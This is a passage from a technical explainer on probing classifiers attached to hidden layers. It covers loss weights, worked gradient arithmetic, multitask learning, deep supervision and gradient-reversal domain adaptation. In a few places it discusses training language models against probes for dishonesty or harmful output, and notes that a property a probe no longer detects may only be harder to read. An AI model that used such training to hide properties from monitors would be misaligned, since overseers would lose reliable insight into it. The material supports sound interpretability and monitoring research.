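# Probing classifiers on hidden layers: reading, promoting and suppressing information during training

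## A classifier on a hidden layer and the weight on its loss

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that predicts some property of an input from the numbers inside one hidden layer of a neural network. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network carries at a given depth. They also use them during training to strengthen or weaken a property in the layer. In recent work on language models, that property is often an unwanted one, such as dishonesty. The effect depends on the weight given to the probe's loss when the network is trained. With a weight of zero, the probe doesn't affect the network, while a positive weight promotes the property and a negative weight suppresses it. The names for these three settings, analytic, auxiliary and adversarial, come from *Neural Stethoscopes* (2018), by Fuchs, Groth and colleagues.

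Setting up a probe takes a few lines of code, but interpreting its score is harder. It is also harder to tell whether a property the probe can no longer detect is gone from the network or only more difficult to read.

### Layers, losses and gradient steps

*Feedforward Neural Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a neural network as a chain of functions, f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))…). Each function is a layer, which takes in a list of numbers and returns another. The last layer produces the network's output, and the layers before it are hidden layers. Each number in a layer's list belongs to one unit, and the units' values for a particular input are the layer's activations. In a typical layer, each unit multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products, and then either applies a simple curve to the sum or replaces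 it with zero if it is negative. The weights are parameters, the quantities that training changes.

An older chapter of the same textbook, *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, explains that the designer gives a meaning to the inputs and targets, while training determines what the hidden units represent. We therefore need a way to measure what they represent.

Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. For a yes-or-no question, the network's last layer gives a number a, the logit, and the logistic function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) turns it into a probability of yes. When yes is correct, the logistic loss is −log σ(a). This loss is close to 0 when the probability of yes is high, is about 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

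The gradient of the loss with respect to a parameter is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Training consists of many gradient steps, each of which moves every parameter a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradients one layer at a time, starting from the output, so a hidden layer's parameters change only in response to the gradient that comes back from later layers. An experimenter who blocks or alters that gradient controls what the layer learns.

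### The two updates

A network can be split at a hidden layer into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder, which includes that layer, turns an input x into activations z, and the decoder turns z into the answer. For example, the main task, with loss L_y, might be to sort product reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. A probe takes the same activations z and predicts something else about the review, such as whether it concerns a film or a book. This is the supplemental task, with loss L_s.

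Fuchs and colleagues give the probe and the main network separate update rules. Write ψ for the probe's parameters, θ for the main network's, and η for the step size:

ψ ← ψ − η · ∂L_s/∂ψ

θ ← θ − η · ∂(L_y + λ·L_s)/∂θ

The first rule always updates the probe to reduce its own loss, whatever the value of λ. In the example, the probe keeps getting better at telling films from books. The second rule updates the main network to reduce the sum of its own loss and the probe's loss, L_s, multiplied by the loss weight λ. The L_s term affects only the encoder's updates, because the probe takes its input before the decoder, so the decoder's parameters have no effect on L_s.

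With λ = 0, the probe is analytic, meaning that it reads the layer without its loss affecting the main network's updates. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare such probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. The usual way to implement an analytic probe is with a stop-gradient, an operation between the layer and the probe that passes activations forward and blocks the gradient going back. The documentation of JAX, a library for numerical computing, illustrates the operation with x² at x = 3. The value is still 9, but the gradient changes from 6 to 0 because the operation makes the program treat x as a constant.

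When λ is above 0, the probe is auxiliary. Training adjusts both the encoder and the probe to reduce L_s, which favors activations that make the supplemental task easier. An experimenter would choose this setting in the hope that features useful for the supplemental task also help with the main one. The probe's final performance matters only as a sign that the encoder has learned such features.

When λ is negative, the probe is adversarial, and the encoder's step on L_s increases that loss while the probe's step reduces it. The natural use is to suppress a nuisance factor, a property that correlates with the main label in the training data but should not decide the answer. If most of the film reviews in the training set are favourable, a network can score well by detecting films, but it will then fail on unfavourable film reviews and favourable book reviews.

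In the adversarial setting, unlike the other two, the encoder and probe do not share a goal. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, describe the network and the attached classifier as competing over one objective. Training aims for a saddle point, where changing only one side's parameters cannot improve that side's result. To update the encoder in the direction that increases the classifier's loss, they use a gradient reversal layer, which passes activations forward unchanged and multiplies the returning gradient by a negative number.

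The probe's own updates must keep lowering its loss, L_s. If the probe and encoder both tried to raise L_s, the quickest way would be for the probe to answer "book" for every film and "film" for every book. Its loss would be enormous, but the activations would distinguish the two as sharply as before, and anyone could recover the property by swapping the answers. A poor score is therefore informative about the layer only if the probe was trained to do as well as it could.

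The meaning of λ differs between papers. Ganin and colleagues subtract a positive λ in their update rules, and it scales the attached classifier's own step as well as the encoder's. Setting it to zero would stop the classifier from learning, so it would not produce a working analytic probe. For a comparison network without adversarial pressure, they kept λ at 6 and disabled the flow of the classifier's gradient into the hidden layer, which amounts to a stop-gradient. Fuchs and colleagues keep the probe's learning separate from λ, so a single scale covers all three settings.

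### One hidden unit, worked by hand

A network with one hidden unit is enough to show what the sign and size of λ do. Its encoder has a single weight θ and computes z = θ·x. With x = 1 and θ = 1, z = 1. The decoder multiplies z by 0.5, giving a main logit of 0.5, and the probe multiplies z by 1, giving a probe logit of 1. Both tasks use the logistic loss, and the correct answer to both is yes.

When yes is correct, the slope of the logistic loss with respect to the logit a is σ(a) − 1. For the main task, σ(0.5) is 0.622, so the slope is −0.378. *Backpropagation*, in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the general rule for carrying a gradient back through a multiplication, which is to multiply it by the other factor. Here that factor is the decoder's 0.5, so the gradient on z is −0.189, and since x is 1, the gradient on θ is also −0.189. For the probe, σ(1) is 0.731, so the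 slope is −0.269, and multiplying by the probe's weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. Both gradients are negative, so a larger θ would lower both losses.

The two branches start from the same z, and their gradients add where they meet, the probe's after multiplication by λ. The total on θ is −0.189 − 0.269·λ. A step size of 0.1 gives these results:

| λ | Gradient on θ | θ after the step | Probe's weight after the step |
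|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.458 | 1.046 | 1.027 |
| 0 | −0.189 | 1.019 | 1.027 |
| −0.5 | −0.054 | 1.005 | 1.027 |
| −1 | +0.080 | 0.992 | 1.027 |

The last column is constant because the probe's gradient on its own weight is −0.269 in every row. The probe takes the same step whether the experimenter wants to promote the property, suppress it or leave it alone.

A negative λ reverses the probe's push on θ, but the total push reverses only if λ is large enough in magnitude. At λ = −0.5 the probe is adversarial by definition, yet θ still grows and the supplemental task still gets easier, though more slowly than at λ = 0. The total push reverses at λ = −0.189/0.269, or about −0.70. Beyond that point, suppression harms the main task. At λ = −1, with the decoder held fixed, the encoder's step raises the main loss slightly, from 0.474 to 0.476. This conflict is unavoidable with a single unit because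 both tasks get easier as the same number grows. In a layer with thousands of units, the encoder has more room to make one task harder without harming the other, except where the training data link the two.

The reversal point of −0.70 depends on the probe as well as the network. If the probe's weight is 3 instead of 1, its prediction becomes nearly certain, the gradient it sends back shrinks from −0.269 to −0.142, and the reversal point moves to about −1.33. The effect of a fixed λ therefore changes as the probe learns, which helps explain why people tune λ by trial. Fuchs and colleagues found that very small positive values of λ made too little difference, while very large values of either sign damaged the main task.

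In one round of this game at λ = −1, the encoder's step alone raises the probe's loss from 0.313 to 0.315. The probe's weight also rises in that round, from 1 to 1.027, and the two changes together lower its loss to 0.308. If the probe had taken a small enough step, the loss would have risen instead, on the same data and with the same λ. An adversarial probe's score in the middle of training therefore depends partly on how fast the probe learns relative to the encoder.

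### Which layer, which probe, whose labels, and when

In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) points out that a probing score depends on the probe, the probe's dataset, the network and the network's training data. All of these can differ between two experiments with the same loss weight λ.

A read-only probe can be attached to any layer, and researchers often place one at every depth to compare them. Early layers can be too large to probe directly. The first few layers of the image network Inception v3 have millions of features, and Alain and Bengio had to reduce that number to keep a single probe from taking up gigabytes. When a probe's loss is also used to train the network, its gradient reaches only the parameters up to the probed layer. Fuchs and colleagues attached their auxiliary and adversarial probes just before the output logits, where they found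 the strongest effect on training. A recent language-model study, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), uses a single layer to train against harmful replies but combines probes from layers 20 to 35 to train against dishonest ones.

Probes also differ in power. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and draws one flat boundary through them. Alain and Bengio had two good reasons to prefer it. The last layer of an image classifier is itself linear, so a linear probe measures how close a layer's activations are to a form that the network's own output layer could use. Fitting a linear probe is also a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Fuchs and colleagues used a probe with two layers. The probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* range from one linear boundary to a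 set of sixteen non-linear ones, any of which can flag an activation. A more powerful probe can detect more ways of encoding a property, but it can also compute more of the answer itself, which makes a high score harder to credit to the layer.

Labels can come from the main task or from somewhere else. Alain and Bengio trained their probes on the same image classes that the network was learning, and noted that any other labels could be used. Ganin and colleagues used the domain an example comes from, such as a product category, as the supplemental label. The domain is already known, so the attached classifier can learn from examples that have no main label. Labels for other properties require human judgement and may be coarse. For example, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* fits a probe for harmfulness by labelling every token (a word or piece of a word)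 in a harmful reply "harmful", including tokens that are harmless on their own.

The most recent work centers on when the probe is trained. An experimenter fits a frozen probe before the main training, then holds its parameters fixed while the network trains on its score. Only the network changes, so there is no game between the two. A refitted probe keeps learning from the network's current activations during training. In the language-model study, it takes a fixed number of steps after each network update, and a variant replaces it each time with a new probe trained from scratch. A fresh probe is trained after the network's training has ended. Because the activations no longer change, it can test what remains readable without having to keep up with an encoder.

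### Present, readable and relied on

If a probe predicts a property well, concluding that the network represents the property and uses it combines three claims that need different evidence.

A property is present in a layer if the activations carry any information about it, in whatever form. By this standard, no hidden layer can contain more information about a property than the input does. Alain and Bengio cite the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It implies that a layer that depends on the input only through an earlier layer cannot contain more information about the input than that earlier layer does. Yet their linear probes became more accurate with depth. They explain this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout holds more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the danger in time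 to run.

A property is linearly readable if a linear probe can predict it from the layer better than chance. A layer can encode a property that is not linearly readable. For example, suppose two units each take the value +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and the property is whether they agree. The activations fully determine the property, but a linear probe trained with a logistic loss gives even odds for every input, because its best weights are zero. A probe with a hidden layer of its own can get all four cases right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists "the property is not encoded" among the conclusions that low probe accuracy cannot support, because the probe may be too weak. The survey also warns of the opposite error, in which a very flexible probe constructs the property from stray signals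 or fits noise.

Reliance is the degree to which the network's output depends on the property. A property can be readable from a layer even if the network doesn't rely on it. Suppose a layer has two units and the decoder computes 0.5·z₁ + 0·z₂. If z₂ is +1 for films and −1 for books, a linear probe identifies the subject of every review without error, but changing z₂ has no effect on the network's output. Trained networks also carry information they don't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, reports that probes scored well above chance on linguistic properties the main task did not require, even when the property varied as random noise with respect to that task. Belinkov attributes this gap between readability and reliance to the structure of the method, because the probe learns in a separate step and its score doesn't involve the network's output.

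To test whether the network relies on a property, an experimenter has to change the activations and observe the output. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) removes the property from the layer and measures the effect on the main task. If a linear probe has found the direction w, the simplest way to remove the property is to subtract the component along w from the activations h, which gives h − (h·w/‖w‖²)·w. In the two-unit example, w points along z₂, so the subtraction sets z₂ to zero and the output doesn't change, as expected. Another test takes the component along w from the activations for an input that has the property and copies it into the activations for an input that lacks it. If the output then shifts towards the property, the network was using that component.

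Both results are harder to interpret in a large network. Barez and colleagues note that an unchanged output does not prove that the property is unused, since the network may hold a second copy or reach the same answer by another path. A changed output can also mislead if the removal deleted other information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) clarifies the size of this second problem by comparing the older procedure, which repeatedly fits linear probes and deletes their directions, with two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE. In two of three cases, deleting random directions affected the main task more than the older procedure's targeted deletion did. This never happened with mean projection or LEACE. If the only evidence that a network relies on a property is a drop in performance after the older procedure, the finding needs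 a second test.

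## Positive weight: extra outputs that help training (1990 to 2015, and since)

Researchers were adding extra outputs to neural networks by the early 1990s to improve performance on the main task, long before Alain and Bengio attached read-only linear probes. A network can fit a small training set in many ways, most of which fail on new inputs. Training an extra output on the same hidden layer rules out some of the fits that fail. In most of this work, the extra output's answers are not needed after training.

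### Hints and multitask learning

In *Learning from hints in neural networks* (1990), Yaser Abu-Mostafa used "hint" to mean a fact that the designer already knows about the function the network has to learn. Suppose the function has the same value for x and −x. We can train on this hint without labels by giving the network both inputs and penalizing the squared difference between its two outputs. *A Method for Learning from Hints* (Abu-Mostafa, 1992) represents every hint by examples and treats them like ordinary training examples. A schedule sets how much emphasis each hint receives, either fixed in advance or adjusted to how well the network has learned the hint so far. In later work, the loss weight λ sets this emphasis.

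A hint can also be an extra output. For instance, a designer who knows that the main task needs a certain feature can train the network to predict it. *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) extended the idea to tasks that are merely related to the main one. The tasks share a hidden layer, each has its own output, and their gradients add up at the shared layer. If all the errors are weighted equally, each extra output is an auxiliary probe with λ = 1.

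In one of Caruana's experiments, the main task was to predict steering direction from a simulated view of a road, reduced to a single line of 32 pixels. Eight extra outputs predicted other quantities that the simulator could supply, such as the positions of the road's edges and whether it had one lane or two. Over ten runs, the multitask network had a steering error of 0.058 on test data. Networks trained on the same images to predict steering alone reached 0.069 at their best size, so the extra outputs cut the error by about 16%. The comparison favored the single-task networks, because Caruana tried four sizes of them and did not tune the size of the multitask one. The gains were uneven across the nine outputs, and the error for the brightness of the roadside rose slightly, from 0.037 to 0.038.

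A network with nine outputs could also outperform a network with one for reasons unrelated to roads. The extra errors can add noise to the hidden layer's gradient, which sometimes improves performance on new data, and they make the first layer's steps larger. To test these explanations, Caruana shuffled the extra labels among the training examples, which preserved each task's distribution of answers but removed its connection to the image. Performance fell to about the single-task level. Shuffled tasks can still use up hidden units, so the test leaves open whether a network with less spare capacity simply generalizes better. However, Caruana found that multitask networks still performed better when they were larger than all the single-task networks combined.

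The method can use information that will be missing when the network is in use. Caruana had a database of 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 30 basic measurements taken before hospital admission and 35 laboratory results that usually came later. A network that helps doctors decide whom to admit cannot take the later results as inputs, but it can learn to predict them during training. Among the half of patients that this network ranked lowest-risk, 3.64% died, compared with 3.86% for a network without the extra outputs. The death rate among the lowest-risk tenth was also lower, at 0.74% compared with 0.83%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

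Caruana traced these benefits to the sum of gradients at the shared layer. If two tasks need the same feature F and their labels contain independent noise, training on both averages out some of the noise. Two tasks can also provide information about F on different examples. In *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation*, Caruana gives the example of T = A OR F and T′ = NOT(A) OR F. When A is true, T is true whatever F is, but T′ equals F. When A is false, T equals F and T′ is always true. A network trained on both tasks therefore learns something about F from every example. A clearer signal for F also helps the network find the few inputs on which F depends.

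Caruana calls another mechanism eavesdropping. If one task uses the feature F in a complicated way, a network trained on that task alone may never learn F. When a second task makes F easy to learn, the first task's output can use it from the shared layer.

The tasks also affect which of several solutions training reaches. Caruana built a pair of tasks in which T had solutions A and B, and T′ had solutions A and C. Training on either task alone was equally likely to reach each of its two solutions, but networks trained on both usually reached A. Caruana then changed T so that training on it strongly favored B. T′ now usually ended at C, even though training on T′ alone was still equally likely to reach A. An extra task can therefore steer the main task away from a solution as well as towards one. This effect can be harmful, and Fuchs and colleagues later found a case in which a positive weight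 made a bias worse.

An extra output can predict the same label as the main output. Caruana trained a network to rank pneumonia patients by risk, using a loss designed for ranking. When he added an output that predicted death, trained with ordinary squared error, the death rate among the tenth of patients the network ranked as lowest-risk fell from 0.74% to 0.66%. Among the half ranked as lowest-risk, the rate rose from 3.64% to 3.71%, a difference within the range of chance.

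### Deep supervision and the vanishing gradient

Deep supervision also reuses the main label, but it places the extra classifiers at intermediate layers. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014), in *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, put a classifier on each hidden layer of an image network and trained everything together. For hidden layer m, the classifier adds this term to the total loss:

αₘ · max(0, ‖wₘ‖² + ℓₘ − γ)

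Here ℓₘ is the classifier's prediction loss, ‖wₘ‖² penalizes large weights in the classifier, and αₘ has the same role as λ. Once the sum of the first two terms falls to γ, the threshold for a satisfactory result, the whole expression is zero and the classifier stops influencing the layer. Lee and colleagues could also shrink αₘ as training went on. Both methods leave the last stage of training to the main loss.

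Part of the motivation was the vanishing-gradient problem. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by each layer's weights and the slope of its activation function. If these factors are mostly smaller than 1, the gradient shrinks as it travels back, and the layers nearest the input hardly change. A classifier in the middle of the network gives the early layers a gradient that has been multiplied fewer times.

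On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, Lee and colleagues reached an error of 9.78%, against 10.41% for the earlier network whose architecture they had adopted. On the 100-category version, the error fell from 35.68% to 34.57%. On handwritten digits, networks with and without the extra classifiers both reached almost zero training error, but the one with them made fewer errors on test images. This suggests that the classifiers acted as a regularizer, reducing the network's tendency to fit accidents of its training data.

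Forcing every layer to predict the label might spoil the features that the final layer needs. Lee and colleagues respond that if an early layer already supports a good classifier, the later layers could copy its activations forward, and the final classifier would do as well as the early one. This proves that a good solution exists, but not that training finds it. They also argue that learning is faster with the extra outputs, but they assume that the loss surface is bowl-shaped near the solution.

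A Google-led team used the same idea more sparingly in GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 ImageNet challenge for classifying photographs into 1,000 categories. In *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) attached auxiliary classifiers to two of the network's modules, 4a and 4d, which end at the ninth and fifteenth of its 22 layers. Each classifier was a small network with three layers of parameters that predicted the same 1,000 categories as the main output. The team multiplied both auxiliary losses by 0.3 during training and discarded the classifiers at test time.

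To see roughly why this could matter, suppose every layer halves the gradient. The main gradient crosses 13 layers to reach module 4a and arrives at 1/8,192 of its original strength. The gradient from the classifier at 4a crosses three layers and arrives at 1/8. Even after multiplication by 0.3, it is about 300 times as strong as the main gradient.

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) soon provided evidence against this explanation. It compared training with and without the side classifiers on networks of the same family. The two training curves looked virtually identical until both networks were already accurate, and the network with side classifiers pulled slightly ahead only near the end. If the classifiers helped by counteracting vanishing gradients in the early layers, they should have sped up learning from the start.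 Removing the lower classifier, the one closest to the early layers, also did not harm the final result.

The 2015 paper proposes that the side classifiers work as regularizers. The main output became more accurate when the side classifier included dropout, which switches off random units during training, or batch normalization, which rescales activations using the statistics of the current batch of examples. Batch normalization added 0.4 percentage points. This supports the proposal only indirectly, since a better side classifier might help for other reasons. The evidence against the gradient explanation is stronger, but it may not apply to every deep network. Batch normalization came into use after GoogLeNet and makes deep networks easier to train, so vanishing gradients may have been less of a problem by 2015. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, a talk looking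 back on their method, keep both explanations, saying that side classifiers regularize relatively shallow networks and reduce vanishing gradients in deeper ones.

The benefit in GoogLeNet was small. *Interflow* (2021) puts it at about 0.5% in ImageNet accuracy. In later architectures, simple side classifiers could lower accuracy. *Deeply-supervised Knowledge Synergy* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2019) found that attaching them to two intermediate stages of ResNet-18, a network that trains without convergence problems, reduced its accuracy by 1.17%. Larger side branches, made from the same building blocks as the main network, improved accuracy slightly. A likely reason is that a simple classifier succeeds only if the layer below it has already largely separated the categories. A positive weight then pushes an early layer to separate them too soon, perhaps discarding details that later layers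 need. A larger branch can do more of the separation itself.

### Which layer to supervise, and with what task

*Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015) trains extra classifiers on the main label and uses the gradients to choose where to add them, instead of putting one on every layer. In a network with eight convolutional layers, the extra classifier reads the output of the fourth.

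Another option is to give an early layer a more basic task. Anders Søgaard and Yoav Goldberg tried this in 2016 with a multilayer language network. The main tasks were to divide sentences into phrases and to assign each word a detailed grammatical category. The supplemental task was part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. Supervising this task at the lowest layer worked consistently better than supervising it at the top layer alongside the main task. They attributed this to the higher layers being able to build on the part-of-speech information. *Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts* (2018) applies the same principle to images. It arranges the concepts in a hierarchy and assigns each one a depth in the network, whereas ordinary multitask learning supervises all of them at the last hidden layer.

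The extra task can be even less related to the main one. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, which may be so rare that most of its experience carries no training signal. In 2016 Max Jaderberg and colleagues added tasks that always provide a training signal. Their agent learned to change the pixels in different parts of its view and to predict the next reward from a short sequence of recent frames. Both tasks trained the same network that chose the agent's actions, and neither needed human labels, because the answers came from the game. In a set of three-dimensional maze games, the agent learned about ten times as fast on average as the previous best method.

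### Choosing the weight

Experimenters usually choose λ with a sweep, training the network several times with different values and keeping the one that gives the best main-task result on held-out data. This tests the effect on the main task directly, but each value requires a full training run, and with several supplemental tasks the number of combinations multiplies. Many people settle for a fixed value. Sun and colleagues gave every auxiliary classifier a weight of 1 and found that this worked about as well as Lee and colleagues' scheme, in which the extra losses drop out during training.

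Yunshu Du and colleagues proposed a cheaper guide in 2018, which compares the directions of the two gradients on the shared parameters. If g is the gradient of the main loss L_y and s is the gradient of the supplemental loss L_s, their cosine similarity is

cos(g, s) = (g · s) / (‖g‖ ‖s‖)

The cosine similarity between the main loss's gradient g and the supplemental loss's gradient s is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. If the supplemental loss has weight λ, a small step of size η changes the main loss by about −η(g · g + λ g · s). With a positive λ, the supplemental task therefore speeds up the main one when g · s is positive and slows it down when g · s is negative.

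In this example, two shared parameters have a main gradient g = (2, 1), and the step size is 0.1. Without a supplemental task, the main loss falls by about 0.5. The table shows the effect of adding a supplemental gradient that agrees with g, and of adding one that conflicts with it.

| Supplemental gradient s | g · s | Cosine | Change in main loss, λ = 1 | Change in main loss, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
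| (1, 2) | 4 | 0.8 | −0.9 | −1.3 |
| (−2, 1) | −3 | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

With the conflicting gradient, the main loss still falls at λ = 1, but more slowly, and it rises once λ exceeds 5/3. One version of Du and colleagues' method uses the cosine as the weight when it is positive and omits the supplemental gradient when it is negative. In the table, λ would be 0.8 for the positive cosine and 0 for the negative one. A simpler version adds either the whole supplemental gradient or none of it.

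This rule protects progress on the main training loss, which is not quite the same as performance on new data. A regularizer often works by making the training examples harder to fit. Sun and colleagues' full method, which also trains the classifiers to match one another's predictions, gave ResNet-18 a higher training error but a lower test error than ordinary training. A rule that drops every conflicting gradient could discard gradients that help in this way, so a sweep on held-out data is still the more direct test.

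### Blocks that learn only from their own heads

The main loss trains the whole network in all these methods, but only the last block of layers in greedy local learning. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Moon, Zaheer and colleagues divide a language model into blocks of equal depth and put a stop-gradient at every boundary, so no gradient returns to an earlier block. Every block except the last learns only from an auxiliary head, a small network on the block's output that predicts the next token. The deployed model does not include the auxiliary heads.

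When several machines each hold part of a model, ordinary training sends activations forward and gradients back, so each machine must wait for the ones after it. With local losses, a machine can update its block as soon as it has computed its own loss. Dividing the larger model in the study into four blocks cut activation memory on each machine by a factor of up to 2.2.

Moon and colleagues trained models with about 125 million parameters on roughly 2.7 billion tokens of educational web text, and models with about 400 million parameters on roughly 7.5 billion tokens. They measured the final output's loss on held-out text as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, in nats per token. With ordinary training, the loss was 2.771 for the smaller model and 2.418 for the larger. The table shows how much higher the loss was with local learning,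 for three kinds of auxiliary head.

| Model and number of blocks | Simple head | Transformer head | Transformer head, first block also predicts the token after next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, two blocks | +0.046 | +0.028 | +0.017 |
| 125M, four blocks | +0.132 | +0.078 | +0.074 |
| 400M, two blocks | +0.041 | +0.032 | +0.027 |
| 400M, four blocks | +0.112 | +0.075 | +0.062 |

The simple head processes each token's activations separately. The Transformer head adds a full Transformer layer, which can also combine information from earlier tokens. Switching to the Transformer head alone closed 22% to 41% of the gap. Even the best four-block result for the larger model, +0.062, means the model gave correct tokens about 6% less probability on average than an ordinarily trained model. The differences between heads are mostly well above the run-to-run variation of about 0.0025, although each configuration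 had only one run.

In the four-block models, the first block's head predicted the next token almost as well as the full stack did. The stronger Transformer head lowered every block's loss but did not widen the gaps between blocks. Each block seems to learn mainly to improve its own prediction and does little to prepare features for the next. Training the first block to predict two tokens ahead helped, perhaps because it preserved information that many later layers could still use. Training every auxiliary head to do so made the four-block results worse than next-token prediction alone.

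The stronger head also takes a lot of computation. In the smaller model with four blocks, one Transformer head needs more computation than the three-layer block it trains. Together, the three heads add 78% to the computation used in training, or 39% in the larger model. The comparisons gave every method the same number of tokens and did not account for local learning's extra computation.

Moon and colleagues also tried an auxiliary task that did not involve predicting words. The head was trained to pick out the block's future activations from a set of alternatives taken from the same text. Its loss fell to about 0.28, where guessing would give 8.3. But the block had learned to encode each token's position, which was enough to find the right answer, and had discarded the content of the text. The final output's loss stalled at about 7.25, compared with about 2.9 when the auxiliary head predicted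 the next token.

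## Negative weight: training a layer to defeat its classifier (2014 to 2017)

In 2014, two research groups used a classifier attached to a hidden layer to remove information from that layer. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) applied the method to images, and *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (Ajakan, Germain and colleagues, 2014) applied it to product reviews. The two groups combined their work a year later in a joint paper by Ganin and colleagues. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) traces the basic idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1991 used adversarial predictors to train a layer whose units were independent of one another.

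### Features that give away where an input came from

Labels are often easy to get for one kind of data and hard to get for another. A program can generate half a million labelled pictures of house numbers, but people have to label photographs of real ones by hand. A network trained on the generated pictures (the source domain) may do badly on the photographs (the target domain) because it relies on features that differ between the two. Both groups studied the case where the source examples are labelled and the target examples are not.

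Their method follows from a theorem that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2006. In outline, it limits a classifier's error on the target domain:

target error ≤ source error + divergence + β + a term that shrinks as the samples grow

The divergence measures how well the best classifier of a given family can tell the two domains apart. Experimenters train such a classifier and estimate the divergence as 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate on held-out examples. The estimate is 2 if the classifier makes no errors and 0 if it does no better than guessing. If an encoder removes the differences between the domains, the divergence shrinks, and a decoder that works on source examples is more likely to work on target examples.

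The term β can make this plan fail. It is at least as large as the best single classifier's total error over both domains. Suppose 3s and 8s are equally common, and an encoder gives photographs of 3s the same activations as generated pictures of 8s, and photographs of 8s the same activations as generated pictures of 3s. A probe predicting the domain would do no better than chance, but the decoder would misclassify all the photographs. β would be large, and measuring it would require target labels.

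### Gradient reversal, step by step

Ganin and Lempitsky put a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and a probe that predicts the domain. The layer has no parameters to train. They define it by two rules, which no ordinary function could satisfy together:

R(z) = z  (forward pass)

dR/dz = −λI  (backward pass, where I is the identity matrix)

In the image experiments, each training step used 64 labeled images from the source domain and 64 unlabeled images from the target domain. The decoder predicted the labels of the source images, which gave the main loss L_y, and the probe predicted the domain of every image, which gave L_s.

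During the backward pass, the gradient of L_s reaches the probe before the reversal layer, so the probe's update still lowers L_s. Only the encoder receives the reversed gradient, which is added to the gradient from the decoder. A single backward pass updates the encoder, decoder and probe, so the method runs in standard training software with one added layer. After training, only the encoder and decoder are needed.

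The weight λ, which is positive in this notation, grows during training according to

λ(p) = 2/(1 + exp(−10p)) − 1,

where p is the progress of training, from 0 to 1. It starts at 0 and reaches about 0.46 at p = 0.1, 0.85 at p = 0.25 and 0.99 at p = 0.5. The encoder thus spends the second half of training under almost full pressure. On the scale that Fuchs and colleagues later used, its loss weight runs from 0 to nearly −1, so the probe begins as analytic and becomes adversarial.

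The weight starts near zero because the probe's early signal is noisy. The probe's initial parameters are random, so its gradient has little to do with the features that separate the domains and would disturb the encoder without benefit. Ganin and colleagues did not tune the schedule, and they applied it only to the encoder. They kept the weight on the probe's own updates at 1, which let the probe learn at full speed from the start.

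### How well it worked

The best-known test uses MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on a plain background, as the source domain and MNIST-M as the target. Ganin and Lempitsky made MNIST-M by taking patches of colour photographs and inverting the pixels that a digit covers. People can still read these digits easily, but a network trained on the plain ones cannot. The table gives the target-domain accuracy that Ganin and colleagues reported for this pair and three others. Subspace alignment is an older method that matches the main directions of variation in the two domains' activations.

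| Source → target | Source labels only | Subspace alignment | Adversarial probe | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.25% | 56.90% | 76.66% | 95.96% |
| Generated numbers → street photographs | 86.74% | 86.44% | 91.09% | 92.20% |
| Street photographs → MNIST | 54.90% | 59.32% | 73.85% | 99.42% |
| Generated road signs → real ones | 79.00% | 81.65% | 88.65% | 99.80% |

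On MNIST-M, the adversarial probe closed about 56% of the gap between the network with no adaptation and the one trained on target labels. The 2014 paper reported higher accuracies for all four methods, from 57.49% with source labels only to 98.91% with target labels, but the adversarial probe raised accuracy by the same 24 points. The comparison favored subspace alignment, because the experimenters chose its most important setting to maximize its score on the target test data.

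The method failed to adapt a network from MNIST to street photographs, where accuracy stayed at about 25%. A network trained only on MNIST produced very different activations for the two kinds of image, and Ganin and colleagues suggest that this explains the failure.

On Amazon reviews the benefit was much smaller. Across twelve pairs of product types, accuracy averaged 76.3% with the adversarial probe and 76.1% for the same kind of network without it. The difference was larger, 81.3% against 80.3%, when both networks started from features that another algorithm had learned by reconstructing corrupted reviews. Those features pose a problem for the theory behind the method, because they made product types easier to tell apart than the raw text did, yet improved transfer between them. They don't refute the theorem, which only sets an upper limit on the error, but they show that features can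 transfer well even when a probe can easily read the domain from them.

Without target labels, an experimenter also has no direct way to choose λ. For the reviews, Ganin and colleagues trained a network on the source domain and used it to label the target examples. They then trained a second network in the opposite direction, from the newly labeled target examples to the source domain, and tested it on held-out source reviews. A good λ should give low error on this test. The procedure took too much computation for the image networks, which used the fixed schedule. Gradient reversal remains in use, and *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) includes it in an overview of common techniques.

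### Why the game should remove information

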